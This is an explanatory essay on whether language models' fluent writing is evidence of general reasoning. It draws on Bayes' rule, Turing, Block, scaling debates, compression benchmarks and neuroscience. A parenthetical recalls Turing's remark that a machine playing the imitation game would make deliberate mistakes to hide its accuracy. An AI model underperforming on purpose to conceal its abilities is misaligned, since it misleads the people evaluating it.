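# Does fluency in language models show a general capacity for scientific and economic reasoning?

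## What does it mean to say that fluency shows reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that generates text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on language models. These programs write grammatical, coherent prose on almost any subject. People have long disputed whether this fluency is a sign of anything more, particularly an ability to do science or skilled paid work.

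Here, fluency means producing grammatical, coherent text that fits its topic, whether or not the content is correct or new. A chatbot's confident summary of a book that does not exist can be as fluent as its summary of a real one. General reasoning capacity means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in many fields, which includes forming and testing new concepts.

### How a language model works

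A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... The words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and computes again.

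The probabilities come from a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in a huge collection of books, web pages and transcripts. A separate program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The network's writing becomes fluent as its predictions improve, though nobody has programmed in what a noun or a grade is.

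After pretraining, a network continues whatever text it gets but does not yet follow instructions well, so companies train it further. They may have workers choose the best of several replies and use the choices to adjust the weights. The general method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from a verifier, a procedure that checks answers reliably and with little computation, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

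A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this later training and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model that engineers have connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task with many steps. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program will open the files, write a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

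"Language model" can refer to a network trained only to predict text, or to one that was then trained at length on scored mathematics problems. Evidence about one may not apply to the other, and people who argue about "what language models can do" do not always say which they mean.

### What would count as reasoning

Scientific reasoning includes posing a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it, revising it if it fails, and sometimes inventing a new concept. It is possible to be good at some of these and bad at others. For over a thousand years, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre revised their model by adding epicycles (circles upon circles), and their predictions improved. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre instead, but his model didn't predict better than the old one until Kepler had worked on it. Someone who scored only predictions would have given Copernicus little credit.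 Similarly, a machine might be excellent at testing and revising hypotheses within a scheme that people had supplied, but hopeless at proposing a new scheme.

Economically useful reasoning means finishing work that somebody would pay for, to the standard the buyer expects, when the work contains problems that the worker has not already met in much the same form. The notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguish a machine that matches a person at any price from one that does so for the price of hiring a person. This difference matters much more to an employer than to a philosopher. The notes also mention that a company may be willing to pay more for a microscope than for a human being. Since microscopes do not reason, market value alone is not enough to show reasoning, and the work must include unfamiliar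 problems too.

### Three claims

People who say that fluency shows reasoning may mean any of the following:

1. The guarantee claim: whatever writes fluently can reason.
2. The evidence claim: a system that writes fluently is more likely to be able to reason than we would otherwise have thought.
3. The training claim: the training that yields fluency also yields reasoning, at least if it goes on for long enough and on a large enough scale.

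The guarantee claim and the training claim are easy to confuse. A fluent model's absurd answer to a simple question weakens the guarantee claim but does not refute the training claim. Suppose that a network learns grammar and style early in pretraining and learns to solve unfamiliar problems only near the end. Stopping the process halfway would leave a fluent system that cannot reason, so the guarantee claim is false. The training claim is still true, because the same procedure produces both abilities if it continues. Model size could matter in the same way as training time, and the existence of small models that write fluent stories makes the example more plausible.

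The opposite mistake is to treat a reasoning model's success on a hard problem as strong evidence about pretraining. The success is some evidence that the model's training as a whole produced reasoning, but weaker evidence that pretraining did, because the reasoning may have come from the later reinforcement learning.

Some of the best-known disagreements in the field concern the training claim. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", because the text is about people and things, and predicting it well requires knowing about them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had written with the philosopher Jacob Browning a year earlier that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. The Yale Review quotes both. Taken strictly, LeCun and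 Browning's claim applies to pretraining on text. It is less clear what it implies for an agent that has learned by running programs and seeing the results.

### How much should fluency change our minds?

The evidence claim is a claim about probability, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to work it out. Let R stand for "this system can reason" and F for "this system is fluent". Then

P(R | F) = P(F | R) × P(R) / ( P(F | R) × P(R) + P(F | not R) × P(not R) )

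where P(R | F) is the probability that the system can reason, given that it is fluent.

Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 can reason, so the prior probability that a system can reason is 10%. Suppose that 95% of the reasoners are fluent, but only 5% of the 900 non-reasoners are. That makes 95 fluent reasoners and 45 fluent non-reasoners, or 140 fluent systems in all. Learning that a system is fluent therefore raises the probability that it can reason from 10% to 95/140, or about 68%.

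Next suppose that 90% of the non-reasoners are fluent. Then 810 of them are fluent, and the probability of reasoning given fluency becomes 95/905, or about 10.5%, so fluency is almost no evidence of reasoning. If 50% of the non-reasoners were fluent, the probability would be about 17%.

Throughout, 95% of reasoners were fluent. People tend to have this figure in mind when fluent writing impresses them, but they can conclude very little from it. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes give an example of the same error. Suppose you get an email announcing that you have won a car. If you had won, you would almost certainly have heard about it, so winning is the hypothesis that makes the email most probable. But spam is so much more common than winning cars that the email is probably spam.

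The result also depends on the prior, which people disagree about. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 95% on the favourable assumption and at about 51% on the unfavourable one. But the two assumptions still give very different results, and most of the dispute about the evidence claim is over the last percentage, the share of non-reasoning systems that would be fluent anyway.

Our experience of people suggests that the percentage is low. An adult who writes clearly and at length on a new subject can usually think about it, and one skill is a fair guide to related skills. But people, unlike language models, have not absorbed a large part of the internet. The Yale Review essay argues that a bar exam or an IQ test rests on assumptions about human memory that a language model need not satisfy. The same is true when we judge someone's thinking by their prose. Fluency and reasoning may also go together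 in machines, but the correlation in people does not show that they do, so we have to estimate the percentage from evidence about machines.

There is also the option of looking for better evidence, that is, for some performance that reasoners manage and non-reasoners mostly do not.

### Turing's game and Block's tape

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play well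 enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He presented this as conjecture and argued that conjectures can lead to useful research.

The game has come down to us as a test of chat, but Turing wanted more from it than that. He liked question and answer because it lets the interrogator bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and his specimen questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. (The specimen answer to the sum is wrong by a hundred. Turing remarks elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing to win would make deliberate mistakes, since its accuracy would give it away.)

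Turing also compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, the examiner suggests, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. Each question depends on the previous answer, and the machine has to give reasons, which matter more to the examiner than fluency.

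Turing considered the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new", which is close to the present doubt about machines and science. He replied that nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what he had been taught. He added that people undervalue working out consequences because they wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. This is a good defence of deduction, but it gives less support to the idea that machines can invent concepts.

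Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect performance under questioning would not guarantee intelligence. He imagines all the strings of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large and clever team picks out the strings in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say at each point, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour, answering sensibly whatever the interrogator types. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that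 the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which by his own estimate would need to store about 10^1500 strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That seems right as an objection to a definition, but the example is less useful as a guide to actual machines. A model with 175 billion weights cannot hold 10^1500 conversations, so a program that stands up to long and varied questioning must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though not necessarily reasoning. Block also imagined a hybrid that combines a modest store of replies with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1960s program, which passed for a psychiatrist by spotting key words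 such as "father". On a short test with known questions, a program could feasibly just store the answers. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its internal processes. If Block is right, a transcript can never quite establish whether a language model reasons, and researchers have to find out how the model arrives at its answers. Asking the model better questions is more promising if Ben-Yami is right.

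Block wrote that if engineers gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibited would be its own. The tape machine in his argument never learned anything, so the argument counts against the guarantee claim but not the training claim.

### Language as an "AI-complete" problem

Computer scientists, meanwhile, had a reason to expect fluency and general intelligence to arrive together. They called a problem AI-complete if solving it required a machine with human-level intelligence. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, lists understanding and speaking a natural language as well as a human as an example. The reason, according to Alex_Altair and Costanza R in *AI-Complete*, is that understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge. A reader needs some idea of what grades are for to follow even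 the sentence about the professor.

The name "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. Every problem in the class NP can be converted efficiently into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Arguments that language is AI-complete usually don't include such a conversion, which would have to show how to turn a program that understands English into one that proves theorems or designs experiments. They rely instead on both problems looking very hard and on people using the same minds for both.

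Nick Bostrom reported in *Superintelligence* (2014) that many people then held this idea. In his account, if someone built an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult, that AI would in all likelihood already be able to do everything else human intelligence can do, or be a very short step away. The condition is an adult's level of understanding, and a machine's fluency does not establish that it meets this condition. But the idea can look like a prediction that fluent machines will have general intelligence, and that reading later mattered when researchers argued over GPT-3.

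The same chapter describes a precedent in chess, where a special-purpose algorithm was enough to play like a grandmaster. People had reasonably expected this to require general intelligence, since the game appears to call for abstract concepts and flexible plans, but the resulting programs could do nothing else. If fluent writing is a similar case, the share of non-reasoners that can write fluently is nearer 90% than 5%, and the glossary listed two natural language problems as one.

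## Why might learning to predict text produce reasoning?

A language model in pretraining has to predict whatever people have written down, including proofs, laboratory reports, court judgments and the last chapters of detective novels, while a chess program only has to play chess. People who hold the training claim think this difference matters because a model can predict some of this text well only by working something out.

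Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a book with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody and is about to name the criminal. Grammar and style narrow the next word to the characters' names, but only someone who has followed the clues can give most of the probability to the right one. Sutskever concluded that a network that gets better at predicting such words understands the text better.

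Huang then asked him directly about reasoning, and he was more cautious. He said GPT-4's reasoning was not quite at the level of its other abilities, that asking a model to think out loud helped a great deal, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a program trained to predict human text need not stop improving once it is about as clever as the people who wrote it. He suggests that somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers that are each the product of two primes, with each number followed by its primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a program predicting the primes has to factor the product, and nobody knows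 a practical way to do that when the primes are very large.

Yudkowsky expects no language model to manage large primes, but other cases are less extreme. Scientists write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened, but a reader predicting that section has to know how the experiment will turn out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write case histories of patients with a new disease. They can record the symptoms without understanding the disease, but anyone predicting the next line would do better with some grasp of how it works.

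This refutes the idea that human writing limits what a model could usefully learn by predicting it. Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic pointed out that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to answer people who thought imitation could not make a system smarter than the text it imitates. Another commenter accepted that a perfect predictor would have to be very smart, but saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could get anywhere near perfect prediction.

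That is the better objection. It leaves the incentive standing and asks how strong it is, and whether training can act on it.

### What reasoning is worth in bits

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token, measured in bits, is

loss = −log₂(p)

The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave it 1/4, and zero if it gave it 1. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

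Suppose two models predict 999 tokens of a 1,000-token passage equally well and differ only on one token, which is the result of a calculation. One model doesn't do the calculation and gives the correct token a probability of 1%, for a loss of 6.64 bits. The other does the calculation and gives the correct token 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Averaged over the passage, the difference of about 6.5 bits is only 0.0065 bits per token. If the average loss is 2 bits per token, the ability to do the calculation reduces it by about 0.3%.

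A model that became 1% better at predicting everything except calculations would gain 0.02 bits per token, three times as much as it would gain from learning to calculate, and it could do so by learning a few more names and phrases. Training can therefore lower the average loss in many ordinary ways before calculation becomes one of the better ways left. When a model does learn to calculate, the change may hardly show in a graph of the loss, so two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in what they can work out.

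Training changes a model's weights more after a bad prediction than after a good one, so a calculation the model gets wrong has a noticeable effect each time it appears, even if calculations are rare. But many tokens with a high loss are unpredictable. A random digit in a telephone number adds about 3.3 bits of loss whatever the model has learned, and the training procedure has no label to distinguish such a digit from the answer to a sum.

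In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern describes all of pretraining in these terms, counting bits per character instead of per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model gets down to about 5 by learning how common letters and spaces are, to 3 or 4 by learning which words exist and how punctuation works, and below 3 by learning which words tend to appear together, such as Jefferson and Washington. Its sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and between 1 and 2 bits they sound human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern estimates that people can get to about 0.7.

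On this account, a model is already fluent when it could still reduce its loss by several tenths of a bit per character. Gwern thinks that removing the rest mostly requires what we would call thinking, such as keeping track of who is alive, knowing that ice cream put in a freezer does not melt, or following a dozen schemers at a dinner party. One of the essay's examples is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she" with equal probability. This adds 1 bit to its loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Any human reader would notice the mistake, but it barely changes the average. Errors such as killing off a character who is talking ten sentences later add far less.

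Gwern summarizes this as "the last bits are deepest". Under the scaling hypothesis, a simple network will keep improving its predictions if people make it larger and train it on more varied data with more computing power. On this view, reasoning emerges because it is the easiest remaining way to predict better.

### Other ways to lower the loss

A model that has read reviews of the detective novel can name the culprit without following the plot. It can also use the conventions of the genre. Suppose there are ten suspects. Guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 3.32 bits, while a reader who has solved the mystery and is 95% sure has a loss of only 0.07 bits. A model that has only learned that the helpful family friend is often guilty might put 40% on the right person, for a loss of 1.32 bits. It would have made about 60% of the improvement from even guessing to solving the mystery, without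 any deduction.

Gwern's answer to this problem is that shortcuts work only up to a point. Small networks, or networks early in training, tend to memorise, because memorised examples and superficial features are the quickest to learn. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 billion pairs of five-digit ones, so a table covering all the arithmetic on the internet would be enormous. At some point the general method takes less room and predicts better.

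This argument is persuasive for addition, where one short procedure covers a great many examples. It is less persuasive for working out why a particular experiment failed, where examples are scarce and no two are quite alike. Gwern concedes that memorising the answer may be the best a learner can do on rare problems, and that flexible thinking helps most on problems that are similar but not identical.

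Even if reasoning would improve a network's predictions, training may not produce it. Training moves the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the predictions slightly, and there may be no such path from a network that matches patterns to one that reasons. Gwern lists several ways the argument could have failed. Reasoning might have needed more text than exists, impossibly large networks, or a different design, or the network might have used all its capacity to absorb more facts. Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, like a magic trick.

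A network computes each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each of its layers, but the person who wrote the token may have thought about it for hours. Yudkowsky mentions this to show how demanding it is to predict text, but it is equally a reason to expect networks to fail. Text that shows its working offers a way around this difficulty. Each line of a textbook solution follows from the previous one by a short step. A network that has learned these steps can write them out and read them back, as Sutskever's advice about thinking out loud suggests. Pretraining may therefore teach the individual steps rather than the ability to produce an answer at once.

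Finally, pretraining rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. Much of the internet was written by people who were wrong, and a model that predicts a confused author well should reproduce that author's mistakes. A pretrained model may therefore have abilities that it seldom displays. In 2021, the pseudonymous writer janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when the task was described in plain English, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when the request looked like documentation for Python code and included no examples. The code contained no extra information about how to sort. If a model sorts reliably after reinforcement learning, it is therefore hard to tell how much of that ability is new.

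### More abilities, or just more reliable ones?

Janus was commenting on the most careful criticism of the scaling argument from that period, by a blogger who had read tens of thousands of samples of machine writing. Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the argument into four steps:

1. More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may go on falling until only true randomness is left.
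3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write an advanced mathematics textbook, for instance, or play every part in a debate among leading economists.
4. The loss falls fast enough for this to matter in practice.

He accepts the first three steps and rejects the last. Somebody will pay for a noticeable gain in intelligence if it takes ten times the computing power, but if it takes 10^100 times, the third step is true without having any consequences. The 1,000-token example shows why he could worry about this, since the abilities we care about may account for only a very small part of the loss.

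Believers in the fourth step relied mainly on the fact that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2. Gwern wrote that the loss had halved between the two, but that figure appears to come from comparing a loss in bits with one in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). Converted to the same unit, Gwern's numbers show a fall of about a quarter, and they come from different collections of text. The correction does not settle much, because people disagreed about whether GPT-3 could do anything new.

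Nostalgebraist thought that it mostly could not. In his view the great advance had come with the smallest of the new models, such as the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and greater size only removed noise from abilities that were already there. He had three main reasons:

- OpenAI tested GPT-3 by showing it up to about 100 solved examples of a task. On most tasks it then did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task separately.
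- Some of GPT-3's apparent learning was nothing of the kind. Janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often had not attempted a translation. The examples told a competent translator that somebody wanted a translation.
- Large models wrote sensibly for longer than small ones but failed just as badly in the end. He quotes GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, in which Dumbledore dies, turns up alive in the hospital wing, and gives way to an inane review of the film.

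He predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but thought this would remain a relative weakness and lead to little.

Some of this needed correcting within months. When nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, he added that he had written it without knowing of BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. In its organisers' preliminary results, performance on two tasks improved smoothly with model size, as he would have expected, but performance on two others jumped suddenly at around 100 billion weights. He had known of only one such jump, in GPT-3's arithmetic. In a later post, *gpt-4 prediction*, he called it odd that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. Nobody had a theory that linked a given loss to a given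 ability, as Gwern noted in 2020.

Janus accepted much of the description but argued that reliability matters more than it seems to. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake means failure, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. On nostalgebraist's account, a model that improves this way has learned nothing fundamentally new, but it can now do a job it could almost never do before. He had not considered this argument and thought it a good one, though he noted that it applies only when the success rate per step is passing through the critical range. He added that arithmetic ability may have appeared suddenly because it needs several steps in a row.

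His description has held up better than his forecast. Sutskever said in 2023 that GPT-4's reliability had surprised him, and that the open question about these networks was less whether they had some ability than how dependably they showed it. But the forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning is no longer plausible. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems call for original proofs. These results refute the forecast for language models as a whole but not for pretraining alone, since those models had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

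### Do better predictors reason better?

If learning to predict text produces reasoning, models that predict text better should do better on reasoning tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked this with 31 publicly available models and 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

The title refers to an old equivalence between prediction and compression. Any program that predicts text can also compress it by assigning shorter codes to more probable tokens. With the best possible code, a token the program gives probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, which is also the program's loss on that token. Some researchers have long held that compressing well and being intelligent are the same thing, and Sutskever has said that a belief in compression guided OpenAI from the start.

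Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress about 100 million characters of recent web pages, program code or mathematics papers. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They compared the results with benchmark scores for general knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area the correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line and the sign is negative because better predictors need fewer bits. A model's compression predicted its average score across all three areas to within about 3 percentage points.

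This regularity is striking, particularly because the models came from different companies and differed in design, but it depends on matching the text to the test. When the researchers compared mathematics scores with how well the models compressed ordinary web pages, the relationship was much weaker. The study therefore supports a link between predicting mathematical writing and solving mathematical problems, but gives less support to judging a model's mathematics by its general prose. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that such work treats code as a kind of natural language, although code has strict syntax and expresses its abstractions explicitly. A linear relationship found for natural language need not hold for code.

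Huang and colleagues left three models in the Qwen series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, out of the mathematics calculation. These models had scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a statistical check suggested that their training data had included practice questions from two of the benchmarks, and possibly test questions from one. The researchers also included only well-trained models that had been through pretraining alone, so their straight line cannot show how reasoning first appears or what later training does to it.

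Even a perfect correlation between prediction and test scores would not show that learning to predict text produces reasoning. A company that spends more on computing power and collects better data will usually get a model that predicts better and scores better on tests, and the two improvements might have little to do with each other. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues investigated this by comparing models of different sizes, trained on the same data, that had reached the same loss. These models performed about equally well whatever their size, which is evidence against the idea that size matters by itself. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, models stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, as we would expect if reasoning develops only after prediction is already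 good. Because the models shared their data, the result does not show that every way of lowering the loss would work equally well.

Researchers can also use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for the abilities behind test scores. Suppose pupils who do well in French tend to do well in German, and pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in physics, but a French mark is a poor guide to a physics mark. We could explain this pattern with two hidden quantities, a gift for languages and a gift for mathematics. Factor analysis estimates how strongly each test depends on each of these quantities, called factors. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that depend on it most.

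Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this to 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. One covered comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising it. Another covered reasoning, including mathematical problems and abstract patterns. The third, which they called language modelling, consisted of three tests of predicting English text and one of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is the factor closest to bare fluency, and its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship at all, or with a fairly strong one. (Neuroscientists report a comparable separation in people, whose brains handle language and much of reasoning in different regions.)

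The study also allows a rough test of the shared-resources explanation. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If size were all that connected the two abilities, their correlation would be about 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. It was 0.22, so model size is enough to explain the whole connection in this sample.

The samples behind this result and the correlation of −0.95 were very different, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Burnell and colleagues mixed purely pretrained models with models that companies had trained further to follow instructions. The further training was associated with higher reasoning scores but worse prediction of ordinary text, which would weaken any link between the two. Their reasoning factor also depended heavily on the two largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1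 on a scale where the average was 0. The next best model scored 1.0. GPT-3, which had the same number of weights as those two versions but no instruction training, scored about 0. Nearly all the purely pretrained models did so badly at reasoning that there was little variation among them to explain. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, although a second method of analysis found much the same three factors.

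Later work with more models has focused more on what the abilities have in common. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in human test scores for over a century. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or something more like accumulated expertise, and the two are hard to distinguish in models trained on so many textbooks.

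Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, relies on this common element for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. A fitting procedure chooses these numbers so that the formula

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that the models actually achieved. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. This makes the index useful for following progress over several years, during which old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. But the formula gives each model only one ability, so a model that has improved at mathematics and one that has improved at comprehension may both simply move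 up the scale. Nor does the index separate pretraining from the later training that most of these models have had.

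## Can there be fluent language without reasoning?

Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) use such cases in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* to argue that a person or a machine can be good at language without being good at thinking, or the reverse.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to achieve things in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. The paper calls it a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking.

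Fluency requires slightly more than formal competence, because fluent text also has to be coherent. Mahowald and colleagues give this example of a mistake that language models make: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but a writer who kept track of what Arthur owns would not follow the first with the second. Keeping track of a situation is part of functional competence, so even fluency requires a little of it.

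### Language and thought in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow and oxygen. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues use it to find each volunteer's language areas. The volunteer reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the researchers mark the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. These regions, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up the language network.

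The same volunteer can then do other tasks in the scanner. According to Mahowald and colleagues, the language network responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is stated in words.

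Scans show which brain regions are active during a task, but not which ones the task depends on. Brain damage gives better evidence of that. Global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, may leave a patient with only a few words. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley et al., 2005) describes three men with severely impaired grammar who could still work out sums with brackets, which have a nested structure much like that of a complex sentence.

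In a 2024 *Nature* article, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used evidence of this kind to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. But the aphasia cases show thought without language, and a fluent machine that cannot reason would be the reverse. The closest human parallel that Mahowald and colleagues describe is semantic dementia. People with this disease can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures. They lose knowledge of the world more than reasoning, so the human evidence is weaker for fluency without reasoning than for reasoning without fluency.

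Some neuroscientists also dispute the general picture. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention two published criticisms. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough object that the case relies too heavily on fMRI, while Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. There is also some evidence that language and arithmetic interact. In 2018, Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya reported that when people handled a structure in a sentence or an arithmetic expression, it affected how they then handled a similar structure in the other.

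### From brains to machines

Even if language and thought are separate in adults, language may have helped thought develop. The three men in Varley's study had spoken normally for most of their lives before their brain damage. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late, and that even in adults, knowing particular number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers. A skill that people learn partly through language could therefore survive the loss of language, which is compatible with the training claim.

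A machine also does not have to be organised like a brain. Mahowald and colleagues accept that systems with different internal designs can behave in the same way, and that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. But they claim that predicting the next word appears not to be enough in practice. They expected better results from systems with separate parts for language and reasoning. Engineers might build in this separation, or it might develop during training.

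Mahowald and colleagues drew their evidence from the models of the time. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 had similar trouble with large numbers. The Olympiad results have since shown that these were not permanent limits of language models, but they don't show that word prediction alone can overcome them. Mahowald and colleagues had already observed that functional skills, unlike grammar, often need further training.

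The brain evidence weakens one reason for trusting fluent machines, which is that clear writing and clear thinking go together in people. If separate brain systems produce them, a machine might write clearly without thinking clearly.

### Babblers and an octopus

The economist Robin Hanson argued in the blog post *Better Babblers* (2017) that people often talk without much thought too. As a professor, he tried to teach students how the concepts of a subject fit together, but found that the median student mostly learned which words go with which. He called these associations low-order correlations, because each involves only a few things. Most students got exam questions wrong when these associations suggested a wrong answer. He thought that low-order correlations were also enough for most polite conversation and much of what people say in inspirational talks. He called this way of talking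 babbling and expected machines to get better at it.

If Hanson is right that a lot of human talk involves little reasoning, a machine can imitate that talk without reasoning. A larger share of non-reasoning systems would then be fluent.

However, very simple correlations do not produce fluent text. Mahowald and colleagues give a sample from a program, based on the text of *Moby-Dick*, that chooses each word using only the previous two. The program wrote that the meaning of life is "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2, by contrast, wrote grammatical sentences, and most of its sequences of five or more words did not occur in its training data. To write "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", a model has to match "are" with "keys" across the six words between them, and it has to do the same in sentences nobody has written before.

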